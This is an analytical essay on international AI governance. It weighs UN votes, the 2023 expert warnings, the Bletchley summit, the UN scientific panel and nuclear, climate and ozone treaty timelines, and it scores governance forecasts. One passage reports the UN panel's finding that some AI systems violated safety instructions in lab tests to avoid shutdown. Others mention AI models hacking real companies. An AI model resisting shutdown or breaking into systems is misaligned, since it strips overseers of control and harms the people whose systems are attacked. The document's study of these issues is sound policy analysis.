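### Mistaking a free vote for support

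The main risk in testing theories on UN votes is mistaking support for a resolution that requires nothing of states for support for burdensome rules. Suppose 40% of states would accept a burdensome rule, such as paying into a fund or opening data centres to inspectors. Suppose also that 98% of those states and 95% of the others vote for a resolution that requires nothing of them, because a yes vote pleases other governments. A yes vote then raises the probability that a state would accept the burdensome rule from 40% to only 41%. If instead the state pays into the fund, and 70% of the willing states but only 10% of the others would do so, the probability rises to 82%.

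A government that votes against a popular resolution accepts some embarrassment, so the American vote against the resolution in February is better evidence of the American position than any of the 117 yes votes is of another country's position.

WAICO's signatures have the same weakness. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first of the 38 signatories to ratify the agreement, and that the organisation was not yet fully operational at the time. Ratifications, budget contributions and seconded staff would show which members want more than nominal membership.

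The UN process offers similar measures. Under Resolution 79/325, voluntary contributions to the panel and the dialogue should be public, so a researcher can compare what governments pay with how they vote. Spain took on a small cost of this kind by offering to host the panel's first meeting in person.

The second dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, will be a harder test than the first. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold negotiations to reach "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that states still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. A text that names specific duties and still wins Chinese and American support would count against realism. A text on access that comes with funding would count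 against the more pessimistic Global South theories, which expect rich states to keep control of resources. If the text is vague, universalists can reasonably say that two years is too short, but they should then say how long would be enough. The dialogue has no guaranteed meeting after May, so the Assembly's decision in September 2027 on whether to renew it will also show how much states value a forum that has so far cost them almost nothing.

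## Whether expert agreement on AI risk moved governments

The United Nations set up its scientific panel on AI so that governments could work from the same evidence. Haas argues that experts who agree can also change what governments want. In 2023, prominent AI researchers warned that the technology could cause human extinction, and within six months Britain held a summit on extreme risks and opened an institute to test for them. The sequence fits Haas's theory, but governments were also reacting to ChatGPT and meeting the heads of AI companies.

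### Haas's four criteria

Experts form an epistemic community, in Haas's sense, only if they share four things:

1. Values that give them a reason to act.
2. Beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would help.
3. Standards of validity, which are criteria for weighing evidence in their field.
4. A policy aim to which they apply their expertise.

A shared faith in scientific method is not enough, because people who have it can still interpret ambiguous data differently.

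AI safety researchers meet the first criterion fairly well. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers and company executives signed it, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Other AI experts have different priorities. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, takes long-term risks seriously but works on present harms, and complains that the movements most concerned with the distant future receive "outsized resources".

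Experts agree less on causes. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is alarming, but about half or more put the chance lower. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement, has acknowledged that there is less scientific consensus on AI than in climate science, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*.

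Safety researchers are weakest on shared standards of validity. Scholefield and colleagues report that many consider model testing an immature science, partly because small changes to a prompt can change the result. Researchers also disagree about who has to prove what. Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough to justify stopping a dangerous model, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe.

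These researchers want more oversight but do not agree on a plan. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, while the May statement proposed nothing specific. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulation at training computation thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference.

A network like this could persuade officials that AI is dangerous without agreeing on what governments should do. Haas's theory would then predict official warnings and money for research, but few limits on what companies may build.

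### From the 2023 warnings to Bletchley

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | More than 1,000 researchers and technologists call for a pause; Britain proposes to regulate AI through existing regulators |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| June | Sunak announces the summit |
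| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the Bletchley summit and launches its AI Safety Institute |

Sunak shared the extinction statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as in "a state of panic" when he announced the summit soon afterwards.

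But the statement came too late to have introduced the subject to Sunak. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published six days earlier, lists "existential threats" among the risks he discussed with the company heads and mentions £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The March letter or private advice could still have influenced him, but when broadcasters asked him about extinction, he pointed to his meeting with the companies.

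*From Turing to Tomorrow* offers another explanation, in which progress at the London company DeepMind began to worry some people in Britain around 2012 and ChatGPT made the concern urgent in late 2022. If so, the experts' warnings and the government's response may both have been reactions to ChatGPT. Experts could still have influenced the government, because in Haas's theory officials turn to experts when something new confuses them.

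Advisers then moved into government, which is how Haas expects experts to make their influence last. TIME reports that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI firms, helped design the taskforce in spring 2023. Byline Times (2023) names Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, as a member. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, it kept its chairman, Ian Hogarth, and its outside advisory board, according to the UK Government. This is the best evidence of expert influence in the sequence, because researchers who had warned of dangerous capabilities now had public money to test for them, and the institute's work matched what they had asked for.

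Washington had similar advisers. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Daily Beast, in a hostile article, adds that the RAND Corporation heavily shaped Biden's 2023 order and had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy. Money and jobs gave these experts access to officials, but showing that they changed a decision would require more evidence, such as a clause in the final order that RAND proposed and earlier drafts lacked.

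The Bletchley Declaration repeated the warning in a milder form, referring to "catastrophic" harm but never to extinction. After the summit, Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts writing the report had full discretion over its content. Governments were therefore paying for advice they did not control, and they had not promised to follow it.

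### The hard test of 2025

The scientific work continued while the Paris summit moved away from frontier risk and the Delhi summit did not return to it. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024 and the full version in January 2025, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*. The *International AI Safety Report* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki lists an update in October 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026.

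Not all of this evidence counts against the experts' influence. In December 2023, before either version of the report existed, Trump promised to repeal Biden's order. France had settled the direction of the Paris summit by July 2024, before the full report came out, but it did have the interim version and a year of public warnings.

France also had its own experts, who sat on the AI commission that had largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. Britain and France each chose an agenda that suited the experts they had appointed. Either the experts persuaded their governments, or the governments appointed people who already agreed with them.

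Haas expects established experts to keep their influence through institutions even after the balance of power shifts. The reports and the institutes did survive, but a report can be published without influencing any government. By November 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was attacking the network behind the warnings. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign with "propaganda money". His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the campaign's effect. A better test would compare American opinion before and after the campaign, or between people who had and had not seen it.

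### Warnings in 2023, a demonstration in 2026

The administration that employed Sacks changed its behaviour after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Within weeks, officials were drafting an order on testing, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department effectively forced two of the company's models off the market for 18 days. The warnings of 2023 had led to summits, testing bodies and, in the United States, a reporting requirement, but none of these measures took a model out of use.

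The Trump administration dismissed the experts' warnings in 2025 but acted in 2026 after Mythos demonstrated its hacking capability, with no election in between. This is a better comparison than Biden's response to warnings against Trump's response to Mythos, because the president stayed the same. But the kind of danger may have mattered as much as the proof, since hacking has more obvious victims than loss of control does, including banks that can appeal directly to the Treasury.

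Governments still needed experts after the demonstration. Haas points out that officials rely on someone to interpret raw data for them. Britain's institute, a product of the 2023 warnings, tested a rival model that was almost as capable as Mythos. But the first and most important interpretation came from Anthropic, which had built Mythos.

Experts have sometimes moved governments to act without a disaster to demonstrate the danger. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that a group of American experts played a key role in creating nuclear arms control. No nuclear war had taken place, so leaders depended on the experts' theories and models.

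### The UN panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva dialogue. The panel found no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under control, and noted that some systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It warned that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Companies still define their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification.

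The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. Mythos is an example, since the strongest government action came only after somebody had built the dangerous model.

The panel recommended no policies. At the launch, held hours after Washington had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, a journalist asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, replied that recommendations would politicise the work and damage its ability to supply evidence, according to a UN transcript. He wanted to keep facts separate from preferences, and cited the political fights over summaries by the UN's climate panel (IPCC). Ressa said that avoiding prescriptions made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Another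 journalist objected that decades of describing climate science had not been enough.

The co-chairs defended this as a principle, but they had little choice, because the resolution that created the panel requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive". The panel therefore has no policy aim of its own, so it is not an epistemic community by Haas's definition. Its members can belong to one, and Bengio said that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates elsewhere. The report also comes close to advice in places, such as where it suggests that national and regional safety institutes may help countries build the capacity to govern AI.

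Two scientific reports reach similar conclusions, but they are weaker evidence of expert agreement than two independent reports would be. Bengio led both, and the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran worked on both, so some of the overlap probably comes from the same people reading the same studies.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came too late to shape what governments asked for in Geneva, because they had sent in their priorities between January and June. No government has visibly changed its policy because of the report. The next annual report should be a fairer test of whether expert agreement moves governments, since it will inform the negotiations in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

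### The dispute over independence

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a dispute over the panel's independence from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and more say in nominating its experts, and rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

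Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the panel for naming its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and for publishing no declarations of members' interests. They say this is not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are a reason to demand disclosure but don't show that anybody changed a finding.

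Tucker and colleagues also make two criticisms that bear more directly on expert agreement. They argue that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, despite warning that developers assess their own systems, and that it understates disagreement among its members. Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on", but the printed disclaimer describes only a broad consensus, in which members are not expected to endorse every point, and is the safer guide to how far they agree. The panel does present some conflicting evidence, such as a study that found a 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, and a Danish one that found almost no effect.

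Tucker and colleagues also suspect that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe reflects the research interests of prominent members. The report's structure supports this only partly, because three of its eight main findings are about concentrated power and unequal access.

### Unofficial dialogues between scientists

For expert networks to make American and Chinese policies converge, scientists from the two countries need to be in contact, and they are. Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American ones since 2017, and that the two countries' researchers also collaborate on AI safety. Scientists from China and Western countries have met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which issue consensus statements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines", including one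 that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

No such red line appears in any text that the American and Chinese governments have published together. Human control does appear in both the scientists' and the governments' statements, but the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022, before the dialogues began, to keep human control over nuclear weapons. The scientists may have helped persuade Beijing to accept the idea in 2024, but the shared wording is not evidence that they did.

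A researcher could test this by listing unusual phrases from each scientific statement, leaving out any that officials had already used, and searching for the rest in later official drafts in English and Chinese. If officials copied a distinctive definition of an AI incident from a scientists' statement into the rules for the new US–China channel, that would be close to smoking-gun evidence of the scientists' influence.

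### Experts, companies and decisions already made

Companies may have been a more influential source of expertise than independent scientists. Sunak met their representatives in May 2023, and a company's model alarmed Washington in 2026. The two groups' influence is hard to separate, because executives signed the extinction statement and researchers move between laboratories and governments. Scientists may also have persuaded the companies first. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) notes that most research on epistemic communities has looked narrowly at groups of scientists, which leaves little guidance for a network that also includes companies.

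Cases in which scientists and companies wanted different things are more useful. The leading companies found voluntary testing acceptable, and governments adopted it. The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted a pause, but the companies kept building and no government imposed one. This supports company influence as the explanation, although a pause was also a larger request and many experts opposed it. The Commerce Department did overrule a company in June 2026, but it did so over hacking rather than because of a general warning.

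Governments may also use experts to justify choices they have already made. The table uses assumed probabilities to compare that explanation with the claim that expert agreement was the main reason governments acted.

| Observation | Expert agreement as main cause | Experts as justification |
|---|---|---|
| Britain funds frontier testing and a scientific report in 2023 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| France turns away from frontier risk in 2024 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
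| The Trump administration dismisses warnings but acts on a demonstration | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The probability that expert agreement was the main cause falls from 50% to 36%. A smaller role for experts fits the record better. Politicians had several reasons to respond to AI in 2023, and safety researchers were a large part of why the response included testing models for dangerous capabilities.

The briefing papers that Sunak received between March and May 2023 would help settle the British case. If officials proposed the taskforce and then looked for scientists to endorse it, experts mainly served to justify it. If scientists proposed it to officials who had planned nothing similar, that would be considerable support for Haas's theory. Britain normally opens such files after 20 years, so researchers will have to wait until about 2043 unless someone obtains them sooner.

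## AI governance compared with the early nuclear and climate regimes

Three years after the Bletchley summit, no government has accepted a binding international limit on the frontier models that it or its companies may build. Whether that is slow depends on how long governments took to deal with earlier dangers. If they usually need a decade or more, three years of weak agreements are poor evidence for or against any theory.

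AI is usually compared to nuclear weapons and environmental damage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that AI, like nuclear weapons, could cause human extinction, and that restricting it, like restricting pollution, would reduce short-term profits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds that such comparisons can help even where the technologies differ, because it is also useful to learn that a solution used for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

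### Four timelines

The numbers in brackets are years since the starting date.

| Years | Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | Climate, from 1988 | Ozone, from 1974 | AI, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Baruch Plan (1), dead by early 1947 (2) | Expert panel (0), treaty talks begin (2) | Research plan (3) | Bletchley (0), company pledges (1), UN panel set up (2), US–China incident channel (3) |
| 4–8 | "Atoms for Peace" speech (8) | Framework convention (4), in force (6) | Decision to draft a convention (7) | |
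| 9–13 | International Atomic Energy Agency (12) | Kyoto Protocol (9) | Vienna Convention (11), Montreal Protocol (13) | |
| 14–18 | Partial test ban (18) | Kyoto in force (17) | Montreal in force (15) | |
| 19–23 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (23) | Copenhagen pledges, not binding (21) | | |

The first attempt to create a nuclear regime failed. In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control the facilities and materials needed for atomic weapons. It would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons before establishing controls, and neither side changed its position. Governments did not create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1957. The agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology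 and checks that its assistance is not used for military purposes.

Climate negotiators started faster, with the framework convention coming four years after the founding of the expert panel, according to the United Nations' *Climate negotiations timeline* (2018). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for developed countries and took another eight years to enter into force.

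Ozone protection is the standard example of success. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer. Thirteen years later, governments agreed to control the gases. UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* records that every party to the agreement had stopped making and using CFCs by 2010.

AI governance is at least as far along as each of these regimes was at the same age. In 1948 diplomats were still holding token debates on the Baruch Plan, which had already failed. In 1991 climate negotiators had only just held their first meeting, and in 1977 the ozone regime consisted of a research plan. The first binding limits listed in the table came after 18 years for nuclear weapons, 9 for climate and 13 for ozone.

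Even a binding limit did not always restrain much. The Nuclear Museum quotes the US State Department's judgement that the 1963 test ban "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". The superpowers tested underground instead.

### When to start the clock

The wait for a binding limit on AI has at least three plausible starting dates. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments met at Bletchley a year later. As of December 2026, the wait has therefore lasted 14, 4 or 3 years.

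Each starting date follows a different rule, and whichever rule is used for AI has to be used for the nuclear and climate regimes too. The next table gives the years from each starting date to the first binding limit.

| Starting point | Nuclear | Climate | Ozone | AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific breakthrough | 25 (from 1938) | 101 (from 1896) | 13 (from 1974) | 14 (from 2012) |
| Event that caught the public's attention | 18 (from 1945) | No single event | 2 (from 1985) | 4 (from 2022) |
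| First intergovernmental plan, panel or summit | 17 (from 1946) | 9 (from 1988) | 10 (from 1977) | 3 (from 2023) |

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896. Under these rules, AI governance looks slow only when compared with ozone governance, and only in the first two rows. A researcher who counts AI from 2012 but climate from 1988 will find AI five years slower than climate, but only because the two start dates mark different kinds of event.

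Historians of a single treaty also have to choose when to start counting. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* starts in 1955 and counts a little over eight years of negotiation, while Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* starts with the Baruch Plan and counts more than 17.

### Which regimes to compare

Negotiations over nuclear weapons, climate and ozone all produced binding limits, which is partly why people remember them. Comparing AI only with such cases repeats the mistake Geddes found in studies of fast-growing economies, which was to choose cases by their outcome. Autonomous weapons are a useful case to add. Chesterman recounts that a UN expert called for a moratorium in 2013 and that states took up the subject in 2014. Their expert group has met every year since 2017, but after 12 years there is still no treaty.

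This estimate includes unfinished cases by counting the years they have lasted so far. The three completed regimes took 18, 9 and 13 years to reach their first limits, a total of 40 years. Adding 12 years for autonomous weapons and 3 for AI gives three limits in 55 years, or a chance of about 5.5% a year. If that chance is constant, the median wait is 12.7 years, compared with about nine without the two unfinished cases. Five cases are far too few for a precise estimate, but a median of around 12 years is a reasonable working figure.

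Studies with larger samples address a narrower question, how long governments spend bargaining. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements with no fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. An AI treaty that expired after five years might therefore be quicker to agree, and expiry would suit a technology whose rules go out of date. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 negotiations and found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. A UN proposal might therefore slow down an AI deal that governments regard as a security matter. Formal bargaining over limits on frontier models has not begun, so there is no bargaining time to measure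 yet.

Treaties also take time to ratify. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature 27 months ago and is not yet in force. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, by KEI, a group that works on intellectual property, gives a median wait of 1.86 years and a mean of 3.42 for 21 treaties mainly on other subjects. The convention has already taken slightly longer than the median. But these averages can include only treaties that entered into force, so they understate the usual wait.

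### Weighing three years without a limit

The AI record is censored, meaning that it stops before the outcome of interest has had time to occur. A short calculation shows how little we can conclude from the absence of binding limits so far.

Suppose one theory predicts a binding agreement after a median of 12 years, with the same chance every year. The probability of no agreement after three years is then 0.5^(3/12), or about 0.84. Under a theory that predicts no agreement ever, such as a strict version of realism, that probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.84, or about 1.19, so three years without an agreement is only weak evidence for the second theory over the first.

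| Years without an agreement | Probability if the median wait is 12 years | Probability of the "never" theory, from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 24 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 40 | 0.10 | 91% |

The absence of a treaty would have to last about 40 years to favour the pessimists by ten to one, so an earlier answer would require other evidence.

Three years without an agreement is evidence against the expectation of quick results. If a theory implied a median wait of two years, the probability of no agreement by now would be 0.35, and the evidence would favor the theory that agreement will never come by almost three to one.

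Starting in 2012 adds little to the pessimists' case if the earlier waits are also measured from the scientific breakthrough. Those waits were 13, 25 and 101 years. With a median of 25, the probability of waiting at least 14 years is 0.68, and the probability of the "never" theory rises only to 60%. The 12-year median gives a lower figure of 0.45, but it is measured from when governments or the public took notice, so it doesn't fit a 2012 start.

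Assuming a constant chance is also a simplification. None of the three completed regimes produced a binding limit in its first eight years, probably because governments first had to agree on the science and draft a text. If the chance in the first few years is close to zero, the absence of an AI treaty after three years has almost no value as evidence.

### Verification, ownership and speed

The averages are useful only if AI resembles the older cases in whatever made those slow or fast.

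Disagreement over verification delayed the nuclear test ban for years. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check for underground explosions, and Moscow feared the inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its arsenal. In 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished in 12 days.

AI governance faces a similar obstacle. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' model weights and training. Negotiators could again choose a limit that outsiders can check from a distance, perhaps on the largest data centres. The concentration of chipmaking would help. According to Belfield, many steps in the process have only one to three companies each, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international supply controls has between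 6 and 59 manufacturers. But such a limit would not cover copies of a finished model, much as the test ban did not cover underground explosions.

Critics of the nuclear comparison often stress that companies own AI models, whereas governments owned the bombs. Regulators also have far less money than these companies. Chatham House compares an industry estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 with the €1 billion that the European Union allocated to enforcing its AI Act. States also tend to ask less of companies than of themselves. According to Chesterman, states committed in the Global Digital Compact to keeping their digital laws in line with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights.

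Private companies made CFCs, as they now make frontier AI models, and governments still restricted the chemicals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial help for developing countries. No safer product on sale does everything a frontier model does, and this lack of a substitute may be a bigger obstacle to AI governance than who owns the technology.

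The speed of a technology's development matters mostly because it determines how much the technology changes while governments negotiate. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb 4,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima 16 years earlier, so explosive power had grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Belfield (2024) notes that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and considers another 10,000-fold increase possible between GPT-4 and 2030. That would be a factor of about 3.7 a year. The comparison is rough, because explosive power is an output and computation is an input. But at those rates, training computation would grow as much in under five years as explosive power did in 12. Governments that took the usual 12 years to agree on an AI treaty would be regulating a very different technology from the one they started with.

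If the chance of a serious accident stays at 1% a year, the total risk is 11% over a 12-year wait for an agreement and 6% over a six-year wait. If the chance starts at 1% but grows by a quarter each year as models improve, those risks are 43% and 11%. Halving the wait reduces the risk far more when the technology moves quickly, because the last years of waiting are the most dangerous. An agreement negotiated at a historically normal pace can therefore still come too late.

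### Whether institutions follow crises

If a crisis can speed up the creation of an international regime, the probability of a crisis is more useful to a forecaster than the average time regimes take to form. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA "emerged from the shadows" of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chatham House makes the more cautious claim that international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. It cites the Chernobyl disaster, which led to conventions on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks.

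The timelines support this only in part. Of the eight institutions and treaties that governments created in the nuclear, climate and ozone columns, two clearly came within three years after a sudden shock in their own field. The test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, as did the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The Montreal Protocol came a little over two years after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer.

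The other cases fit the crisis claim less well. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the paper on the ozone hole was published, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. The convention contained no controls, so a defender of the crisis claim can argue that foresight produced only a framework and that alarm produced the limits. But the Kyoto Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both set limits without any sudden shock. Hatz reports one explanation for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is that the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

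Chesterman could reply that climate change is a slow crisis and that Hiroshima led to every nuclear treaty. But that would make the claim almost impossible to refute, because any agreement reached during a decades-long crisis comes after the crisis began, and even the IAEA, founded 12 years after Hiroshima, would count as a response to it.

Crises that produced little governance matter just as much to the test and are easier to forget. Hiroshima made the Baruch Plan thinkable, but the plan still failed. Chatham House cites the 2017 WannaCry attack, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day but produced little international governance because no institution had the authority to respond. Covid-19 killed millions of people but led to few binding rules. A crisis can also set cooperation back. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960,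 the test-ban talks collapsed and did not recover until Eisenhower had left office, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

The cases fit better with the narrower claim that a crisis speeds up an agreement governments have already prepared. By 1962 diplomats had argued over a test ban for seven years and knew what divided them. When the Vienna Convention authorised the UN's environment programme to start talks on a protocol, only a small group of scientists had heard of the ozone hole. Baruch had a crisis but almost no preparation. If this is right, the network of safety institutes and the UN scientific panel may matter more than their modest output suggests, because governments could use them after an accident.

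Chatham House's March 2026 paper drew its conditions from past crises, so they need testing against new cases, such as one that followed later that year. Over the summer, AI models broke into real companies' systems, and in September the United States and China announced their incident channel. The order of events fits the paper's conditions, and the case also fits its view that narrow technical crises are the easiest to coordinate on. But the two presidents had already discussed AI guardrails in May, before the break-ins.

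The paper also expects the best results when harm falls on all the major powers equally, but an AI accident might harm them unequally. If an American model shut down hospitals in China, Beijing might treat it as an attack, and the AI talks could end as the test-ban talks did in 1960.

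## Scoring forecasts made in 2023 and 2024

Three years is long enough to check what people expected to happen by now, though too short to show whether governments will ever accept binding limits on frontier AI. International relations theories seldom include dates, but some people who argued from them in 2023 and 2024 gave dates for their forecasts. The accuracy of those forecasts is an indirect test of the theories.

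The test has four steps:

1. Collect dated statements from several camps before looking up what happened.
2. Separate forecasts from proposals. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a proposal is a claim about what should.
3. Give each forecast a deadline and a test that an outsider could apply.
4. Score it.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts:

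**Brier score = (p − o)²**

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), but 0.30 by claiming certainty.

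A low score doesn't prove skill, because some questions are easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so forecasters have to be compared with one another on the same questions.

### Proposals that look like forecasts

Much of what scholars wrote in 2023 was advice. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that governments could create: a scientific commission, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint safety research project. Only the commission has a close counterpart today, in the UN scientific panel. Ho and colleagues never said governments would create any of these bodies, and they discussed how each might fail, so the paper can't be scored as one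 correct forecast out of four. They did warn that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", but no outcome could prove that warning wrong, because difficult things sometimes succeed.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting safety standards. Members could then ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues wanted negotiators to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. The Bletchley summit took place in November 2023, so the six months ended in May 2024. Missing that date should not be scored as a forecasting error, because it was a target and not a prediction.

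Treating a recommendation as a forecast can also give an author undue credit. On 13 October 2023, Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI in person, perhaps right after a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in San Francisco. The presidents discussed it 33 days later, but Kissinger and Allison had not predicted that they would.

Company leaders' calls for an agency like the IAEA are also hard to score. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the world was "likely to eventually need" one. They gave no date and didn't predict that governments would create the agency. That October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in The Guardian's *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* that governments should start with a scientific body like the UN's climate panel.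 According to OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*, Hassabis hoped for a research centre after that and perhaps "one day" an auditing agency. Governments have taken only the first of these steps.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis was still asking for a global watchdog in July 2026, but now wanted the United States to lead it. His 2023 proposal fits institutionalism and his 2026 proposal is closer to hegemonic stability theory, though neither is a forecast.

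Literature reviews are a poor source of forecasts. Hatz's review on nuclear history, for example, left out works that made no recommendations, so all 43 works it covers contain proposals.

### Statements that can be scored

*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, August 2023) predicted that a handful of companies would largely determine AI's path "for the next few years", whatever policymakers did. It also said that all incentives pointed to continued government inaction. Yet *Making rules for AI before it's too late*, from GZERO Media, which Bremmer founded, gives Bremmer and Suleyman's answer to whether states can learn to govern AI in time as "yes". A sympathetic reader could therefore call the essay right whether or not governments acted, and only its prediction about companies is specific enough to check.

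Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* also implies a forecast. It argues that no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival, which suggests that neither Washington nor Beijing will stop building frontier AI. The paper also claims that AI's speed "makes lengthy negotiations impossible". Taken literally, this is wrong, since diplomats spent eight months negotiating the terms of the UN panel. If it means that long negotiations will finish too late to matter, nobody can check it yet.

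The sceptics were often as vague as the optimists. The title of Watson's *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, published around June 2023, judges a model but does not predict an event. The Washington Times (2023) quoted warnings that China could not be trusted on AI rules, but China has since promised too little for anyone to test those warnings.

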